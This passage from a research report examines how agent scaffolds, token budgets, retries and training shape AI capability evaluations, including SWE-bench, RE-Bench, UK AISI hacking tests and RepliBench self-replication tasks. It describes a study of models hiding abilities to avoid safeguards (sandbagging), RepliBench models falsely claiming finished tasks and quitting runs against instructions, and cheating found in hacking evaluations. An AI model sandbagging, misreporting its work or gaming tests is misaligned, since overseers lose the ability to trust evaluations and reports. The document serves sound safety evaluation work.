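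On the easier tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank as the Claude models got stronger, as predicted. It was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the three, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder tasks, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model had the largest, and Starace rejected the prediction. Opus solved 56% of the harder tasks with ReAct and 84% with the scaffold that had separate roles.

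These figures leave out runs disrupted by a fault in Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap for Opus on the harder tasks from 28 points to 14. The ReAct agents also had a web browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two scaffolds shared one set of tools, and Opus gained about equally from both, so the tools may explain much of the 28 points. This makes the study weak evidence about how to organize an agent. The cause matters less for the elicitation gap, because an evaluator who used only the ReAct setup would have missed the 28 points either way.

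*Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found that the gain from a more elaborate scaffold depends on the task. On the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, replacing a minimal scaffold with the more elaborate OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for a stronger model. On open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program, the stronger models were, by contrast, the ones that could make use of an elaborate scaffold. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files reliably raised scores, but condensing the agent's history sometimes lowered them.

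Evaluators testing for dangerous abilities mostly care about long, open-ended tasks, where they have the least reason to expect the gap to close by itself.

### Token budgets

Longer tasks need larger token budgets. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. The token count rose roughly in proportion to the human time, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished the institute's simulated network attack "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

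Larger token budgets have raised agents' scores substantially in hacking tests. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the score. Runs with the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average. An attacker could easily afford that, but an evaluator has to pay for repeated runs on many tasks. For the newest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

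In other fields, the gains vary a great deal. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow and measured how much their scores rose.

| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | software repair | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
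| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains there and on Humanity's Last Exam varied widely between models. The small gains in software were measured from budgets that were already large, so they don't show that software agents need few tokens. Some published tests of SWE-Bench Pro stop at around half a million tokens, and UK AISI puts the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens on the two software benchmarks at about 25%. Consistent with this, METR's comparison of scaffolds found that raising the limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed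 the time horizon.

Newer models also gain more from a large budget than older ones. In 2024, METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off earlier than their successors, most of which were still improving at much larger budgets. A limit that was more than enough when a benchmark came out may be too low two years later.

Failed runs can hit the token limit even when more tokens would not have helped, because an agent that is stuck will use up whatever budget it gets. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model hit the limit in about 81% of its failures on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, yet a substantially larger budget brought almost no improvement. The better test of whether a larger budget would help is whether the success rate, plotted against tokens used, is still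 rising at the limit.

Many models also have a setting for how much they reason before each action. *Claw-Eval* (2026) measured the share of tasks that a model completed in all three runs. Raising the setting from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 32% to 56%, while GPT-5.4 stayed between 58% and 62%. Depending on the model, an unreported setting could therefore account for a 24-point difference in score.

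### More attempts

McFadyen and colleagues also let agents submit an answer, keep working and submit again, and gave credit if any submission was right. This raised scores above those for the first submission alone, by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain was 14 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where extra tokens had made almost no difference. Most of the gain on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro came within three or four submissions.

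Part of this gain depends on the agent being told whether its answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points when the agent got this feedback after each try, and 9 when it did not. Without feedback, counting only the first or the last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks, because agents sometimes found a correct answer and then replaced it. The 25-point gain is relevant to hacking, where success is obvious, but it would be misleading for a medical question.

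Running a model several times on the same problem gives similar gains. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang et al., 2026) tested six models eight times each on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. The best model in one of its scaffolds, MiMo-V2.5-Base, solved 37.7% of the problems in an average run and 59.4% in at least one of the eight. It solved 82 problems in every run. On the same two measures, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base rose from 7.4% to 24.2%, but it solved no problem in all eight runs, so its successes are real but unreliable.

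### Further training

That experiment used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not had post-training, the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools. Post-training has produced one of the largest gains measured on agents. METR (2024) tested successive versions of GPT-4 in the same basic scaffold on 195 fairly easy tasks. The base model succeeded on about 5% of them, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30%.

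METR then tried to improve on OpenAI's version. It wrote better prompts and tools, and it trained a second copy of the model on 8,947 human ratings to pick the best of eight proposed actions at each step. Together these changes raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, though the difference could be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent.

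Later evidence supports that conclusion more for scaffolds than for budgets. METR's comparison two years later again found little gain from replacing a good scaffold, but in the hacking results, models that had already had extensive post-training scored much higher when given more tokens.

The 5% for the base model is probably too low, because METR spent only a day or two on prompting it. Qin and colleagues used a format better suited to base models. They presented each task as a log to continue, with the first steps copied from another model's run, and their best base models solved between 37% and 40% of SWE-bench Verified in a single run. The copied steps helped somewhat, and these models are much newer than GPT-4. Still, some of the apparent gain from post-training may be ability that the base model already had but could not show in a chat format.

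Training on examples of agents at work does seem to raise scores, though. One of the Tencent team's own models rose from 10% to 27% on SWE-bench Verified during the stage of training that introduced such examples. That stage also increased the length of text the model could handle, so the examples may not account for the whole gain.

Evaluators outside the developer can rarely do this kind of work. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's service, and thought that full access to the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, might allow substantially larger gains. Anyone who steals a model's weights or downloads an open-weight model has that access. A negative result from prompting alone is therefore weaker evidence about a model whose weights are stolen or public than about one that users can reach only through the developer's service.

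A model could also hide what it can do. Fine-tuning should bring out an ability that a model has but isn't using. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, so if the ability is still absent afterward, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks it. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model tries. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) considers a model that recognizes the purpose of the training and avoids showing the ability, so that its developers will release it without adding safeguards. The study simulates this with biosecurity tasks and with coding tasks from AI research. More attempts and more training would not be enough to make a negative result from such a model reliable.

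### Old scaffolds and new models

Rerunning an evaluation in an old scaffold can make a better model look worse. On CORE-Bench, using the CORE-Agent scaffold, Opus 4.1 scored 51% and the newer Opus 4.5 scored 42%, 9 points lower. Using Claude Code, Opus 4.1 scored about 42% and Opus 4.5 about 78%, a gain of about 36 points. If each model is scored in the scaffold that suits it best, the gain is about 27 points.

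The CORE-Bench team offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. The first cannot fully explain the difference, because Sonnet 4 also scored 14 points higher in Claude Code. The second matches what developers see in their own products. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that scaffolds contain assumptions about what a model cannot do alone that go out of date as models improve.

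Training can also make a model's performance depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a finding that models fine-tuned on transcripts from one scaffold scored up to 29 points lower in another, while base models' scores varied far less. If a developer trained a new model on a particular scaffold, rerunning an evaluation in an older one may measure how well the model handles unfamiliar tools.

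An old scaffold can still suit a newer model. METR first built Triframe for o1-preview, but in preliminary measurements GPT-5 still did better with it than with ReAct. Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct. Very simple scaffolds may last longest because they contain few assumptions. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 37 of the 45 hardest problems in SWE-bench Verified with a scaffold whose only tool is a command line, and 36 or 37 in Claude Code.

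Grading rules can also go out of date. When the CORE-Bench team wrote its rules, the best agents scored around 20%, and few runs got far enough to expose mistakes in the grading. Opus 4.5 often reached correct results by methods the team had not foreseen, and the automatic grader rejected those results. After the team corrected eight tasks by hand and removed one that had become impossible, Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. This 17-point gain came from correcting the benchmark, not from a better agent or better elicitation, but a rerun with the original grader would still have missed it.

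An evaluator can separate the effects of the model and the scaffold by running the old and new models in both scaffolds, raising the new model's token budget until its score stops climbing. This requires access to the old model, which its developer may have withdrawn. If only the old scaffold is available, any task the new model passes still shows that it can do that task, but the tasks it fails may need to be rerun in a scaffold that suits it.

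## Software and research tests repeated on newer models

A rerun gives a newer model a test that an older one took. If only the model has changed, any difference in score beyond chance comes from the model. But evaluators often change the tasks, the scaffold or the software at the same time, so the score differences in many published comparisons have several causes.

### What has to stay the same

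A repeated test should use the same tasks, grading, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts as the original, and the same settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort. Some of these are hard to hold constant, including the token budget when the limit is set in dollars. The leaderboard for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, runs every model in the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with limits of $3 and 250 steps per problem (SWE-bench, 2025). When a developer cuts its prices, $3 buys more tokens, and after an 80% cut, such as OpenAI made for o3, it buys five times as many. The effect is probably small on SWE-bench, since GPT-5 gained little after 30 steps, but it could be large on longer tasks.

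The minimal scaffold has changed too. Version 1 extracted the model's commands from its text and set the temperature to 0 where possible. Version 2 uses tool calls and does not set the temperature. The SWE-bench team warns that scores from the two versions are not necessarily comparable.

When evaluators have to change the setup, they can keep scores comparable by testing the old models again. Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits for the same benchmark in February 2026, and scores rose significantly. The graph in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* therefore shows only results from after the upgrade by default, including new runs of key models. Including the old scores would have credited newer models with a gain that came from the setup.

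A clean rerun measures how much better the newer model does in the old setup. It doesn't show whether the first test understated the older model's ability, or why the newer model does better. The developer may have trained the newer model on this kind of task or in a similar scaffold, or the answers may have been in its training data.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Tests are rarely repeated on newer models with everything else unchanged. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) looked for earlier results from nine models on nine agent benchmarks. They found that only two of the benchmarks had been run in the same scaffold on four or more of the models. They filled the gaps with 21,730 runs in coding, web browsing, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000.

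Repeated tests are rare partly because they are expensive and take a lot of work. The team skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on one web-browsing benchmark because it expected the run to cost about $20,000. Setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, and many scaffolds worked only with particular models. Several scaffolds stopped working when OpenAI removed one option from the interface to o3 and o4-mini.

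Developers released all nine models within about nine months, so the results are more informative about setups than about progress. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench. Setting a model to reason more raised its accuracy in only 15 of 36 comparisons. On web tasks, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models with SeeAct. The result of comparing an old Claude model with a new OpenAI model would therefore depend partly on which scaffold the evaluators picked.

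Keeping a scaffold constant also preserves its faults. On three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. One of the three, a set of web-assistance tasks called AssistantBench, also included an instruction not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information there but gave no answer because it wasn't sure. A newer model could score higher on such a test because it works around crashes better, or just because it is more willing to answer. Kapoor and colleagues discarded one scaffold after finding real test questions among the examples it showed to the model.

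### SWE-bench from 2023 to 2026

In SWE-bench, a model must fix a reported problem in an open-source program, and hidden tests check the fix. In 2023 the highest score was "just a couple of percent", the benchmark's team recalls in its *Show HN* (2025). By September 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.0%, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-evaluation company Vals AI.

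These two figures come from different tests. The 2023 models were tested on all 2,294 problems. They read files that a search program had selected and wrote each fix in a single response, rather than working as agents. Opus 5 worked as an agent on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that human reviewers had screened to remove unclear and unfair problems.

Part of the early progress came from letting models run commands and edit files. The SWE-bench site lists a score of 12.47% in March 2024 for SWE-agent, a scaffold that allowed this. Models of that time would repeat a failed command exactly, or assume that a command with no output had never run, and scaffolds grew complicated to work around these habits. In July 2025 the SWE-agent team tried a much simpler scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of code that pass the model's commands to a computer and return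 the output. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65% with it, compared with about 70% in more elaborate scaffolds.

Vals AI also uses mini-SWE-agent, so its results allow a comparison on the same problems with the same scaffold. The table shows five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to the best one on the leaderboard.

| Model | All 500 problems | 42 problems that take a person 1–4 hours | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
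| GPT-5 | 69.0% | 26% | 575,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.8% | 38% | 2,090,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 50% | 968,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 50% | 978,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 98% | 512,000 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27 points higher than GPT-5 and used slightly fewer tokens, so a larger budget does not explain the gain. On the 42 longer problems, the number solved rose from 11 to 41. Vals AI mostly used each developer's default reasoning effort but ran GPT-5.4 at extra-high effort. Contamination may also have raised some scores.

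In mid-2025, before GPT-5 came out, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark* ranked Claude Sonnet 4 first with 65.0% and concluded that models "still fail to solve real-world coding problems". Sonnet 4 reached 72.4% in another scaffold, so the test understated its ability by at least 7 points. But the best model of September 2026 scored 32 points higher than the original 65.0%. The set has only three problems that take a person more than four hours. No model in the 2025 round solved more than one of them, but by September 2026 the seven highest-ranked models had each solved all three.

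### The model's share and the scaffold's share

When both the model and the scaffold have changed, working out how much each contributed to the gain requires scores for both models in both scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* compiles published SWE-bench Verified scores, including all four combinations for two Claude models released three months apart in 2025.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with added tools |
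|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% |

Going from the older model in the minimal scaffold to the newer model in the fuller one adds 19.6 points. The model accounts for 12.1 of those points if it changes first and 9.2 if the scaffold changes first, and the scaffold accounts for the rest. Neither order is more correct, so the model's share is between 47% and 62%. The same calculation on Terminal-Bench, for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in the scaffolds Terminus 2 and Codex, puts the model's share between 48% and 68%. These scores come from public reports and leaderboards, where settings can differ, so the shares are approximate.

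Over longer periods, the model accounts for a much larger share of the improvement. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 23.2% in SWE-agent and 38.8% in the best scaffold the survey lists for it. Opus 5 scored 74 points above the lower figure, and changing GPT-4o's scaffold closes 16 points of that gap, or about a fifth. Vals AI found no gain from more elaborate scaffolds for recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex.

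The minimal scaffold may exaggerate progress somewhat, because older models depended more on the help it leaves out. In the table above, the newer Claude model scores 12.1 points higher than the older one with mini-SWE-agent, but only 9.2 points higher with the fuller scaffold.

Scaffolds have contributed more in web browsing. WebArena tests agents on copies of shopping sites, forums and similar websites. In BrowserGym, a common scaffold, GPT-4o scored 31.4% and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 51.2%, a gain of 20 points. Switching GPT-4o to WebOperator, a specialized scaffold, raised its score to 54.6%, a gain of 23 points. The BrowserGym results alone would have greatly understated what GPT-4o could already do.

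### When the tasks need repair

Better agents also run into faults in the tasks that weaker agents never reached, as happened on CORE-Bench. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, came out in September 2025. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored about 23% on it, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench*. A year later, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 731 public problems and repaired or removed 480 of them. In one of these problems, agents that followed the instructions reported an app's name as "Sample.app", but the hidden test accepted only "Sample".

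Most of the repairs should raise scores. Of the 480 problems, 403 had the kinds of faults that make correct solutions fail, and 56 either gave away too much of the solution or let incomplete solutions pass. The team also cut off the agents' internet access, which should lower scores because some agents had copied the published fixes from the internet.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 problems in the new version. It is unknown how much of the rise from 23% is due to better models and how much to repairs to the problems, because the eleven systems that Dan and colleagues tested do not include GPT-5 or Opus 4.1. Running either model on the repaired problems would largely settle this. Leaving the faulty problems alone would have kept the test constant, but correct solutions would still have counted as failures.

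### RE-Bench across model generations

METR's RE-Bench contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a training program run faster. The problems are part of METR's suite for estimating time horizons, so METR has tested models from GPT-2 onward on them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* collects the pass rates from METR's published run logs. The table shows selected models from two developers.

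| Released | OpenAI model | Pass rate | Anthropic model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | GPT-4o | 0% | Claude 3 Opus | 0% |
| Late 2024 | o1 | 7% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 9% |
| Spring 2025 | o3 | 19% | Claude Opus 4 | 19% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 38% | Claude Opus 4.1 | 28% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 35% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

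In spring 2024, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic failed every run. Less than two years later, one model passed almost every run, but an evaluator who followed only OpenAI's models after August 2025 would have seen no progress. A rerun on one newer model can therefore miss a change that a rerun on several would find. The test has only seven problems, so each is worth about 14 percentage points. The fall from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3-Codex could come from a single problem, while the rise from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 equals about five problems.

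METR looks for a scaffold that suits each new model, so these are not strict reruns, but it tries to keep the quality of elicitation constant. This makes the results more useful for judging what the best agents can do, but less useful for isolating the model's contribution. Scaffolds are unlikely to explain most of the rise in time horizons, since METR found no clear difference when it compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex.

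GPT-4o scored 0% because it did not reach the threshold in any of METR's runs. The logs record each run only as a pass or a fail, so they don't show how far short it fell.

### METR's re-estimates of old models

The SWE-bench and RE-Bench results mostly come from running new models on old tests. In January 2026 METR also ran old models on a revised test suite, which makes it possible to check the original measurements. METR added 73 tasks to the suite, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed or revised tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. METR then measured 14 of its 33 models again. The table gives the 50% time horizons of seven of them in minutes, with 95% ranges in parentheses.

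| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

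The estimates for both versions of GPT-4 fell after faulty tasks were repaired, so the early figure apparently had not understated GPT-4's ability, at least in the kind of setup METR uses. Remeasuring the March 2023 GPT-4 changed its figure by a factor of only about 1.5. Anyone who took that figure as a measure of AI in general would have made a far larger error, because GPT-5's horizon is 26 times as long by the old estimates and 61 times as long by the new ones.

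The task suite changed, so the old and new figures do not measure quite the same thing. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which may be why the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones. That shift also makes the overall trend look faster. The ranges are wide, and every new estimate in the table falls inside the old range except the one for the November 2023 GPT-4, which is 3.6 minutes against a lower limit of 4.0. The figures for the newest models also depend on tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of that length and estimated the rest.

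The new round did not measure the best GPT-4 could do either, because METR did not fine-tune it or build it a better scaffold. METR's earlier attempt to do so had raised GPT-4's success rate only modestly, which suggests that GPT-4 could score somewhat higher than it did, but still far below GPT-5.

At the same time, METR changed its evaluation software from Vivaria, which it had built, to Inspect, which UK AISI developed. To see how much this mattered, it ran three models on both sets of tasks with both programs. The table gives their time horizons in minutes.

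| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The new tasks raised o3's time horizon by 22 minutes in Vivaria and by 41 minutes in Inspect. Switching from Vivaria to Inspect lowered it by 16 minutes on the old tasks and raised it by 3 minutes on the new ones. The tasks therefore affected o3's horizon more than the software did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon barely changed.

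METR also compared two newer models on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's result was 122 minutes in Vivaria and 164 in Inspect, and Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 in Vivaria and 270 in Inspect. When METR compared scores task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference, and both did better in Vivaria. METR concluded that these two models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, including the prompts, and that Vivaria's scaffold suited them slightly better.

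The estimate for the March 2023 GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes. METR used Vivaria for that model both times, so the drop must come from the tasks and from chance rather than from the software.

### Models that are no longer available

METR did not remeasure the other 19 models. Some were far behind the best models at release, so new figures would hardly have affected the trend. Remeasuring GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the scaffold. Others were no longer publicly available. METR could include the March 2023 GPT-4 and o1-preview only because it had run them on the new tasks before they were withdrawn.

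Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer retest it with better tools or a larger budget to see whether the original test underestimated it. The original score may remain the only evidence of what the model could do. Evaluators can still check whether the old result applies to newer models, as long as someone has kept the tasks and the scaffold.

A model can also change while keeping its name. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without notice, and that services that resell access may serve compressed versions under the original name. Someone who repeats an old evaluation to check the score may therefore be testing a different model.

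Models with public weights avoid this problem because anyone who has kept a copy can test them again. One example is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which Alibaba released in November 2024. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) lists its score on SWE-bench Verified as 9.0% in mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI measured 86.0% in the same scaffold for Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer and slightly smaller Alibaba model. Evaluators can get different results even with the same model and scaffold. *SWE-TRACE* lists 26.0% for gpt-oss-120b and Vals AI lists 33.6%, but that difference is about a tenth of the gap between the two Qwen models.

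Public weights also let researchers train an old model further to find out how well it can perform. *SWE-TRACE* trained two 2025 models on software repair. Qwen3-4B, which is about an eighth the size of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, reached 38.9%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 63.5%. The base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B had averaged 7.4% in the experiment by Qin and colleagues, although in a different setup. Some of the improvement seen when tests are rerun on newer models therefore probably comes from training for this kind of work, which older models could also have received.

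## Hacking and self-replication tests repeated on newer models

When a model fails a hacking test, its developer can use the failure as evidence that the model is safe to release. In August 2024, UK AISI wrote that existing models lacked the abilities needed for certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough to argue that those risks were absent. Later that year, Goemans and colleagues published a template for making this "inability" argument about hacking. The argument covers only the tested model, so a developer has to make it again for each new one.

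UK AISI has studied more than 30 leading models since late 2023, many of them on the same tasks, so its records show how long some of these failures lasted.

### Hacking and software tasks

UK AISI's basic hacking tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which an agent must exploit a weakness in a computer system to reach a hidden piece of text called the flag. The institute sorts the tasks by the experience a person would need, which is less than a year for apprentice-level tasks and typically more than ten years for expert-level ones.

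UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers models released up to October of that year. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* adds results for a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The table gives the success rate of the best model at each date.

| Tasks | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level hacking | under 9% (late 2023) | 50% (2025) |
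| Expert-level hacking | 0% (before April 2025) | 73% (April 2026) |
| Software tasks that take a person an hour or more | under 5% (late 2023) | over 40% (mid-2025) |

The expert-level tasks gave almost no warning of how quickly models would improve. No model completed any of them in the first 17 months of testing. The first success came in 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview completed 73%. Apprentice-level scores were a better guide because they were above zero from the start, so they could show small improvements.

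Part of the expert-level gain may come from a larger token budget. Mythos Preview had up to 50 million tokens per attempt on those tasks, 20 times the limit UK AISI uses for long-run comparisons. On the two easiest levels, UK AISI gave every model from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Mythos Preview at most 2.5 million tokens. It averaged ten attempts for older models and five for newer ones. Cheating may also have inflated some recent scores, since UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

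Keeping the limit at 2.5 million tokens makes models comparable, but it restricts the newer ones, which gain most from extra tokens. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI explains that it uses this limit and a simple scaffold to estimate how quickly hacking time horizons double, although it knows that both understate what recent models can do. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon.

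By May 2026 the best models passed a suite that models had at first failed, and the limit was barely enough to keep the test useful. Only six tasks in the suite take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the limit. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt within the limit, and the sixth on every attempt once the limit was removed.

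The early failures were also partly due to how UK AISI had set up the agents. In one experiment, its researchers spent two weeks improving the prompts, tools and scaffold for a leading model, which raised the model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points at the same token limit. The improved agent reached a 25% success rate with about 13% as many tokens. If the late-2023 models had been held back by a similar amount, a better setup would have brought their apprentice-level score closer to 20% than 9%. This estimate is rough because the experiment used a later model and a different mix of tasks, but it suggests that better models account for most of the rise to 50%.

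Performance on the software tasks improved over the same period with no change in their subject or difficulty, although experts estimated how long each task would take a person instead of timing someone. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, UK AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. If so, a negative result on a hacking test can go out of date even when the developer has done nothing specifically to make its next model better at hacking.

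### RepliBench

The 2023 replication tests had only 12 tasks, too few to track progress closely. In April 2025, UK AISI published a larger set, *RepliBench*. The researchers identified the abilities that self-replication would require and divided these until each part was small enough to test. This produced 20 families of related tasks, most with easier and harder variants. The agents work in a closed environment with simulated versions of services such as payment processors.

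| Ability | Example of a task | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Models struggled against the more realistic defenses |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud-computing account, or pass an identity check | Models were good at renting computers, but none passed the identity check |
| Replicating onto new computers | Set up a copy that can make further copies | Models struggled |
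| Persistence | Keep control of a network of machines | Models struggled |

In 2023, all four agents failed to create a Bitcoin wallet, which is among the easier tasks in RepliBench. By 2025, the best models were good at handling cryptocurrency.

RepliBench tests the components of self-replication separately, not the whole process from start to finish. UK AISI offers failures on these components as evidence that a model cannot self-replicate, but it does not claim that a model that passes every component could.

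The first round covered seven models. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest variants counted. These scores are pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a success rate of about 7% per independent attempt is enough to reach 50%.

Some failures reflected unwillingness rather than inability. Models claimed to have finished tasks they had not begun, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, skipped steps that seemed ethically questionable, or ended their runs early despite instructions not to. Counting all of these failures as inability would make the models look safer than they were.

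One of the models' clearest failures was on an identity check, which required a matching selfie and identity card for an invented person. Many of their attempts were crude drawings. UK AISI predicted that later models would do substantially better, because better image generators had come out after the tests. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models did well at obtaining money as well as computing power. This fits the prediction, but obtaining money covers several tasks, and the overall result doesn't show how models did on the identity check.

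The *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models over a longer period on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with the pass@10 scores. In 2023, an inability argument could be based on failures at nearly every stage. By late 2025, models failed mainly at the later stages, when they had to set up copies on new machines and keep them running. UK AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing.

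That judgment is based on tests of models from 2025. TakeoverBench's *RepliBench* page of public results has not been updated in 13 months and still lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet first, with 68%. Expecting models from late 2026 to fail where the 2025 models did would mean assuming that the later stages had stayed difficult while hacking and software scores rose sharply.

### The first simulated company networks

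A capture-the-flag task tests one skill at a time, but a real attack involves many steps across several computers. To test whether agents can carry out such an attack, UK AISI builds cyber ranges, which are computer networks that imitate an organization's systems. In December 2025, the institute reported that in the first three stages of a nine-stage range, models were getting better at the easiest stage but rarely completed the next two.

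The table shows what happened on three ranges over the following year. Each run had to complete the whole attack to count.

| Range | Model | Reported | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
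| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

The attack on The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended company network, has 32 steps. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. It completed 22 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, completed 16. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, so if only finished attacks counted, it would score zero, the same as far weaker models. But its average was already half the steps, which was some warning that a later model might finish.

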